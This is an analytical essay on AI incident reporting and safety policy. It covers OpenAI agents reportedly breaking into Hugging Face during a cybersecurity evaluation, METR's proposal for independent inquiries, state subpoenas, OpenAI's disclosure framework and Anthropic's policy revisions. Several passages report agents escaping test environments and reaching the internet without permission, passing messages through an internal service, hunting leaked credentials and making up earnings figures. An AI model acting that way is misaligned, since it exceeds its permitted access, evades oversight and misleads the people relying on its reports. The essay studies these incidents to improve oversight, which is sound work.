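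ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, had already asked OpenAI in July to release the details for others in the industry to study. His company's own openness had helped OpenAI to learn. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had left behind and contacted the company, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had seen OpenAI's systems in its own investigation.

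### METR's call for root-cause investigations

METR had asked for a much broader kind of inquiry shortly before. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log every incident in which an agent acts against its developer's intentions, and to investigate the worst ones thoroughly. It wants independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them in depth.

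Such an inquiry would first establish what happened: which models took part, which safeguards were on, whether the agents deceived anyone, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators would then ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would remove it. To find out, they would need to run the models themselves, search the training data and interview staff. In the most thorough investigations, they would also want to retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower first investigation could publish the basic facts sooner.

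The July inquiry supports METR's view that outsiders with good access find things that developers and journalists miss. The proposal has two weaknesses as a way to support organisational learning. First, its central questions are about the agent's motives and training, so staff interviews could reveal who knew what in May only if the terms of the inquiry included that question. Second, asking for a "root cause" can steer people towards the wrong remedy, as the lawn-mower experiments suggested. OpenAI itself lists several conditions that combined in July, including tasks that may have been impossible, agents that never gave up, and messages between agents. An investigation that named only one of these as the root cause would probably leave the others without a remedy.

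METR would presumably carry out some of these investigations, so it has an interest in the proposal. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but METR still depends on developers for access, and a company can decline to invite a harsh critic back.

METR's earlier work also shows that collecting incidents isn't enough. In May 2026, METR published a report, with contributions from OpenAI, on 44 cases in which agents at major developers had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments. That same month, an OpenAI team saw agents on the internet without permission, and the company had a published list of similar cases to compare this with.

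### Subpoenas and official probes

State governments can demand the documents that METR and Redwood didn't see. In August 2026 Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether it had broken the state's consumer protection law. He had also joined colleagues from 14 other states in telling OpenAI to preserve its records and halt its internal cybersecurity evaluations at once, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.

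California followed around the start of October with a subpoena to OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents and risks more generally (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). In the same week, a senior official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, was investigating several AI developers (CNA, *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*). Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's change to a for-profit structure a year earlier, also subpoenaed the company, as Baker (2026) reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

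These probes could help organisations learn by making outsiders more likely to discover concealed warnings, which discourages hiding them. They also provide a forum that can impose consequences, which a voluntary inquiry lacks.

The same documents can also make honesty riskier, though. An engineer who writes "agents are getting onto the internet again" in a company chat may help a colleague notice a pattern, but the message may also become evidence for a prosecutor. If lawyers respond by asking staff to write less down, later teams will find it harder to learn what earlier ones saw. OpenAI says that outside lawyers, and experts hired to assist them, were key partners in its response. Companies often arrange investigations this way because it can help keep the findings confidential. None of this shows that the probes have silenced anyone at OpenAI. They also came after the attack, so fear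 of these particular investigations can't explain why information wasn't passed on in May and June.

Halting the evaluations, as the 15 states demanded, would have prevented another escape from those tests, but OpenAI would have known less about what its models could do.

### Deadlines that OpenAI set for itself

On 16 September OpenAI published its own rules for telling the public about misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. The company seems to have acted partly out of embarrassment. It had just confirmed an incident involving a German wiki, and Reuters had reported that its leaders had known about the incident for weeks and said nothing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

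OpenAI introduced the rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee may flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little more investigation within 12. Employees who think the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders if their colleagues overrule them.

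Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* points out that complex cases have no fixed deadline, and OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack would have been one of them. The promise is therefore weakest for the most serious incidents. Some delay is justified, because publishing an unrepaired flaw in another company's software would invite attacks. OpenAI says it may issue a first notice before an investigation ends. A firm deadline for that notice would have had little downside, and outsiders could easily have checked whether OpenAI met it.

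OpenAI published six reports along with the rules. In one, an agent searched the internet for other people's leaked access keys and later made up earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones. In another, models used an internal service as a message board, much like the one staff had noticed in May. The oldest incident dated from October 2025, 11 months before the public heard about it. OpenAI warns that the reports describe single cases and can't show how common such behaviour is (The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026)), a limitation they share with pilots' reports to NASA.

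This routine is voluntary, and the company picks the cases, judges their importance and hears the appeals. By Bovens's definition it is transparency more than accountability, because no outsider can impose a consequence if OpenAI misses its own deadline. It may still put pressure on the company to act, since journalists can scrutinise a published figure of six days. Employees also get a formal way to raise an odd observation with several teams at once, which might have helped more in May than any public report. In November OpenAI included incident response and disclosure in *Managing frontier AI risk*, its broader description of how it handles risk from training to release.

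### Legal duties and protected near-miss reports

Laws on AI incidents mostly concern harm that has already happened. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in 2025, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic damage, but it also includes some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control. Under this definition, even the attack on Hugging Face might not clearly qualify. The Next Web notes a similar gap in the European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. The code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and the German wiki case did not fit either category well.

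A duty to report serious harm makes sense as a minimum because it is easy to define and hard to evade once the victim knows. But by the time it applied, OpenAI would have missed the chances to learn in May and June.

The obvious alternative is a protected scheme for reporting near-misses, like the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Developers would report events such as unapproved internet access to a body that can't punish them and that would warn other developers. AI developers are in much the same position as United Airlines and TWA in 1974. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also disclosed incidents of this kind months after they happened. OpenAI says it is working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the American government, and wants to agree on more objective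 criteria with other developers and regulators.

Copying the aviation scheme would be difficult, partly because there are so few AI developers. NASA can remove a pilot's name from a report and keep the report useful, and many thousands of pilots could have written it. Only a handful of companies could have produced a report about a thousand agents sharing a message board, and people in the industry could probably guess which one did.

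The protection would also have to cover the company rather than the individual. A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude fears for her own licence, but an engineer who notices an agent on the internet has usually done nothing wrong. Her employer is at risk, from prosecutors, customers or investors. A waiver could, for example, bar regulators from using a promptly filed near-miss report as grounds for a fine. As in aviation, it would have to exclude crimes and actual harm, or a developer could gain immunity for any disaster by reporting it. Prosecutors in several states would also have to agree to the waiver, which looks unlikely while they are issuing subpoenas.

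Even generous protection would not lead people to report events they don't think are worth reporting. Many nurses consider near-misses a normal part of the job, and OpenAI's on-call staff in June thought that the evaluation could safely continue. A scheme that asked them to report "significant" events might well have received no reports. A fixed trigger would be more reliable, such as a rule that staff report any case in which an agent reaches the internet without permission, whether or not they consider it significant. England's health service gave up its general trigger for investigations partly because hospitals kept investigating problems they already understood. AI developers don't yet understand their own problems, so for now they have more to gain from a fixed trigger than hospitals did.

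## Accounts of fixed safety thresholds at AI developers

AI developers already have some experience with fixed triggers, in the form of capability thresholds. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy based on them in September 2023 and replaced much of it in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says the old policy put pressure on staff to find that their models were safe. German aid staff said something similar about their ministry, although Karnofsky was describing a routine he had helped to invent.

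### How the thresholds worked

Anthropic's early policy consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education to make a biological weapon, it needed a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included filters for dangerous requests and protections against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to pause training or release until they were. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

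Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

The policy therefore fixed its requirements in advance and backed them with a heavy sanction that the company would have to impose on itself. It was easier to revise than a logframe that a donor has signed. In the first year, Anthropic found that testing every three months led teams to run frequent tests instead of thorough ones, and it finished one round three days late. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. It also stopped relying on pre-set tests and asked staff to make a case that each model was far enough from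 the thresholds. Anthropic changed the routine in response to experience, so this counts as organisational learning, although the missed deadline also gave the company other reasons to extend the interval.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of AI development.

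| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause, unless the escape clause applies | Delay only in certain cases, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Security against theft by states | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry, but not promised |
| Plans for better safeguards | Set by the requirements for the next levels | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which Anthropic may change |
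| Public account of the risks | Reports on particular models | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some models used only inside the company |
| Outside review | Experts comment on assessments | A public review, compulsory only in narrow circumstances |

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections. By July 2026 it had issued four more versions of its policy, the latest being *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Version 3.1 clarified that the company may still pause whenever it thinks it should.

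Version 3.0 also removed a threshold that Anthropic was finding hard to apply. The old policy required, for any model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, a written case that its risks were acceptable. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later the threshold was gone, and only a much higher one remained. Although the timing looks bad, Anthropic had been working on the rewrite for about a year. It had also already promised to report on the sabotage risks of its later, clearly more capable models, whether or not they crossed the threshold.

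### The cost of finding that a model is dangerous

Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and started pushing for a rewrite a month later. When the new version came out, he explained at length what was wrong with the old one.

The thresholds that worried Karnofsky concerned models that could help well-resourced teams make weapons, or that could greatly speed up AI research. People at Anthropic understood the policy to require protecting such models even from hackers working for a state. Karnofsky saw no way to do this in time without halting development, possibly for years. Yet the company's leaders thought their models might well cross these thresholds within two years.

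A finding that a threshold had been crossed could do great damage to the company and, in his view, bring the public little benefit, because other developers would carry on. He describes enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities and that the safeguards were on track, but he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

A hypothetical example shows how such pressure can bias a verdict without anybody lying. A company tests whether a model can guide a beginner through a dangerous laboratory procedure. The model's ability is borderline, so half of all test runs come out as "crossed" and half as "not crossed". If a "crossed" result only requires the company to switch on a filter, staff accept the first result, and the model gets the filter half the time.

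If a "crossed" verdict means halting all training, staff recheck it, but they accept "not crossed" as soon as they see it. Each recheck is reasonable on its own. Staff might rewrite the instructions and run the test again because the first version perhaps gave too much away, then run it a third time in case the markers were too generous. The model now has to show the ability three times in a row to get a "crossed" verdict. If the runs are independent, a model that shows the ability in half of runs has a 12.5% chance of doing so (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). For a more dangerous model that shows it in 80% of runs, the chance of a "crossed" verdict falls from 80% to 51%.

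The company could prevent much of this by fixing the number of runs in advance, or by checking welcome results as carefully as unwelcome ones. A rigid test procedure can protect people's judgement from a rigid penalty. Anthropic's change in 2024 made its procedure less rigid, since a written case about each model leaves more room for judgement than a pre-set test, and so more room for pressure to influence it.

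Karnofsky's testimony carries some weight because it is awkward for his employer. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, who agrees that the old approach distorted incentives and judgement. But Karnofsky and Thomas both favoured the rewrite, and their account makes dropping a burdensome promise look like an act of honesty. Karnofsky also gives no example of an assessment that the pressure changed. His testimony is good evidence that people felt the pressure, but it doesn't show that a different policy would have led to different assessments.

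He shows that ambiguous results are common. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its models helping to create weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic chose caution when it was able to implement the required safeguards. That fits the idea that verdicts depend on how hard the required safeguards are to implement, though a single case can't establish it.

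### What the old policy achieved

Karnofsky also credits the old policy with some successes. He believes that without something very like it, Anthropic would not have become as good at resisting jailbreaks, which are requests phrased to get round a model's safeguards. Researchers prioritised the necessary filters largely because the policy called for them.

The filters also required a lot of cooperation. Engineers had to build them into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, decide who should be exempt, and make sure partner companies ran the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. A public requirement gave them a common goal and gave one senior officer a reason to keep asking about it. Defenders of fixed routines describe this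 effect as a forcing function, although Karnofsky isn't sure the work was worth all the effort.

He also found it useful to write the reports. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3, it prepared a report for its board and the public explaining why it thought the safeguards were good enough. Staff had to collect information from many parts of the company, which gave them a much clearer view of the biggest weaknesses. Later, when somebody suggested loosening a filter, colleagues would point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Staff at a charity that had to explain each quarter why 40 pumps were still idle might well feel similar pressure.

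The policy led to more security work, but much of it went into protecting model weights, including limits on how much data could leave Anthropic's systems. Karnofsky worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements as a result. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, effort shifted to the task the policy specified.

Higher security levels produced much less urgency because nobody knew how to reach them. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon. Karnofsky concluded that a forcing function works best when the target is ambitious but achievable. If he is right, the old policy failed at the higher levels because its targets were unrealistic, and equally fixed but more realistic targets might have worked.

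### A promise that the company can revise

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, who says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Thomas concedes that Anthropic and many of its staff made the early commitments sound firmer than they turned out to be, and says this showed poor judgement.

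Neither Mowshowitz nor Habryka thinks Anthropic should have kept an unworkable promise just because it had made one. Mowshowitz thanks the company for admitting the change in advance, but he points out that the old policy's only enforcement mechanism was other people's anger if the company broke it. Karnofsky complains that people treated the policy as sacred and were too quick to see any loosening as dishonourable, whereas Mowshowitz thinks that reaction is what gave the commitments their force.

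Critics mainly worry that if a company can revise a commitment when it becomes hard to keep, the commitment may constrain the company only while keeping it is easy. No model had triggered Anthropic's implied duty to pause when Anthropic dropped it, so nobody can know whether the company would have paused. Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI but were giving their own views, already thought a pause unlikely.

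Karnofsky replies that revising the policy took a year of hard work, so the company could not simply change it at will. He also thinks that most of the policy's power came from everyone at Anthropic knowing that a goal was public and had their leaders' support. Missing a public goal would still embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count in performance reviews.

This is hard to reconcile with his main complaint. If the threat of a pause did little to motivate people, it isn't obvious why it put so much pressure on their assessments. Perhaps the threat couldn't motivate anyone to reach an impossible security standard but still worried the people who had to write the verdicts, though this is only a guess.

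The new flexibility also allows a company to do very little. Karnofsky accepts that version 3.0 doesn't force anyone to write a good Risk Report or Roadmap, and says he can't be confident it will work. He expects outsiders to compare what companies publish, so that careful companies put pressure on the rest. Williams and Freund doubt that this is enough, because Anthropic chooses its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest inexpensive additions, such as minimum staffing for the safety goals or a rule that the board must approve the release of very capable models.

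Mowshowitz also cites Chris Painter of METR, who generally welcomed the emphasis on publishing risks but worried that, without a clear line, danger may increase gradually with no single moment that alarms anyone. NASA's waived launch constraint shows that a fixed threshold doesn't always prevent this, but it at least creates an occasion when somebody has to justify carrying on.

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the rewrite but came to support it on balance. They argue that Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise openly. The escape clause would have given the company a reason to claim that its models added little to the existing danger, even if they added a lot. They would therefore expect judgement to be under pressure with the old wording too, but on a different question.

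### Is the Roadmap driving any work?

If Karnofsky is right about forcing functions, Anthropic should be making real progress on its Roadmap. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it has met at least one demanding goal early. It had promised to develop, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Anthropic says it met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September.

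The result is specific and has a fair standard of comparison. Anthropic was only moderately confident in advance that it would succeed, so the goal doesn't appear to have been a formality. But the company set the goal and graded the result itself, and it might have built the system even without the goal.

Some other goals were weaker. In April Anthropic reported that it had achieved two of them within weeks of publishing the Roadmap, by launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report. Launching a project is an output and doesn't show that security has improved. Anthropic then replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

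### Can a company complete every check and still drift?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that developers can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster, because the drift happens through those processes. If so, the choice between the old policy and the new one matters less than who runs the checks and under what pressure.

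They base this on Challenger, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. From these cases and earlier research, they identify four causes of drift. Commercial or political pressure makes caution seem like an obstacle, people treat past success as proof of safety, warnings fail to reach the people in charge, and overseers gradually become too close to those they oversee.

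Barkett and colleagues find a parallel for each in AI. Developers race each other to release models, and every release without a catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for. Safety researchers may have no say over product decisions. The companies also write, run and enforce their own tests, which Barkett and colleagues compare to Boeing employees doing much of the certification work for the aviation regulator. The Boeing comparison is the most convincing, because anyone can check who runs the tests in the companies' own policies.

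*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives another example from Boeing, which argued to regulators that a flight-control system was safe for the 737 MAX because it had worked in a military tanker, although the two versions differed in important ways. The paper warns that organisations may carry out the steps of risk management as an end in themselves. Like the tanker's record, an earlier AI model's good safety record can be misleading if a developer cites it as evidence that a much more capable model is safe.

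Barkett and colleagues chose cases that had been thoroughly investigated, so all three ended in disaster, and they acknowledge that such cases can't show how often drift leads to failure. The analogy also supports more than one conclusion. They say operators at Three Mile Island handled small faults informally and didn't report them systematically. A stricter reporting routine might have helped there, and Barkett and colleagues' proposals include a reporting system modelled on the one for American pilots.

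They concede that everything they observe in AI is also consistent with companies learning and adapting. To distinguish learning from drift, they suggest studying how safety policies change. Revisions should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, whereas drift should make the rules more permissive, with revisions following competitive events. Anthropic's published policy changes allow a rough version of this test.

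| Version | Change | Effect on the rule | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Full tests after six months of improvements instead of three | Looser | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser | A few dishonest employees add little to the risk |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Drops the implied duty to pause, adds Risk Reports and the Roadmap | Both | A single developer can't control the industry's risk |
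| 3.2 (April 2026) | A trust that helps to oversee the company can demand outside review | Stricter | None in the list of changes |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Public reports must disclose redactions, but fewer employees see the full text | Both | Some information is too sensitive to share widely |

The pattern is mixed. Version 2.2 looks most like drift, because Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month that it first had to meet it. Anthropic's stated reason is still plausible, since a jailbreak would give far more people access to an unguarded model than a theft would.

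The company's own account leaves it unclear whether version 3.0 reflects drift or learning. The policy document attributes the change to competition, which suggests drift under this test, while Karnofsky says it was mainly about learning from design flaws. Both can be true, and a company that wanted to loosen its rules could always describe the change as a lesson. A better test would need records of what staff knew about the risks before each revision, which outsiders don't have.

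### Who reaches the verdict, and who pays for it

In the invented example, the staff who tested the model would also have suffered from a verdict that it had crossed the threshold. Readers can judge other safety policies by whether they assign testing to people who would not suffer from such a verdict.

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, and the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The framework resembles Anthropic's old policy, which had a similar exception, so it probably creates similar pressure.

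OpenAI has also proposed safety cases for AI systems, like the document that was meant to show that the RAF's Nimrod was safe to fly. A safety case requires the company to show that its model is safe, so an ambiguous test result means that it hasn't yet done so, whereas under a threshold the same result may mean that the model hasn't crossed the line. But as the Nimrod showed, a safety case helps only if a critical reader can reject it and stop the release.

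Outside evaluators could judge whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access to its models and records, but answers to another organisation. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to let METR assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. METR doesn't lose sales if it finds that a threshold has been crossed, and it has already used its independence. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methods behind a Risk Report, though it agreed that the risk was low. Still, METR relies on the company for access, and it helped develop the original idea of safety policies based on thresholds.

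Anthropic's latest version sets fairly demanding rules for outside reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and they may publish their criticisms as long as they don't reveal confidential details. But a review is compulsory only if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, so the old pressure could return here. The oversight trust can demand a review without waiting for that decision, which reduces the problem.

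That threshold is difficult to apply even with outside help. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed because AI is doing the research. If training normally becomes nine times as effective in a year, doubling the speed would fit two years' progress into one, making training 81 times as effective (9 × 9). The Straits Times reports that in November METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which seems very close to the threshold. But Anthropic had specified in July that the threshold isn't crossed if the overall pace is steady, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. People could therefore accept METR's figure and still disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed.

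Anthropic may have found that same month that a threshold applied. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports, citing the *Financial Times*, that the company had activated part of its policy as it prepared to go public. Karnofsky would expect such admissions to become easier once they no longer required a pause, but more capable models would also make them more likely. Techkoll's article is weak evidence because it is an AI-written summary of another outlet's report.

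The law could also require audits, as Illinois will from 2028. A company can't drop a legal duty when it becomes expensive, which answers the critics' main objection to voluntary policies. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own procedures could approve a company with weak ones. Anthropic already commissions a review of this limited kind about once a year. Companies can also meet legal duties with minimal paperwork. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate whom Mowshowitz quotes, complains that the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with regulation contains nothing binding about models used inside the company.

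Laws change slowly, while Anthropic redefined its AI research threshold three times between February and July 2026, so a law that set such a threshold in detail would soon be out of date. Legislators could instead specify who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and when the results must be published, and let the tests change as people learn more.

### A delay that needs no verdict

Anthropic's newest rule almost entirely removes the incentive to read an ambiguous test result as safe. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, whatever the tests show. Staff could still argue about what counts as a new frontier model, but that is easier to settle than whether a model is dangerous.

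Anthropic set its own wait at 14 days, so it could also shorten the wait. The Straits Times notes that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that safety depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had forced the delay. He said it had let the company move people to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. That number doesn't show how serious the problems were, but it suggests that the usual schedule had left a lot of useful work undone.

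In April, Mowshowitz had promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a real cost. The six-week delay is short compared with the years Karnofsky thought the old policy might require. Mowshowitz also still calls the company's best practices woefully inadequate in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But the delay shows that Anthropic could slow down alone, at least briefly, without a rule forcing it to.
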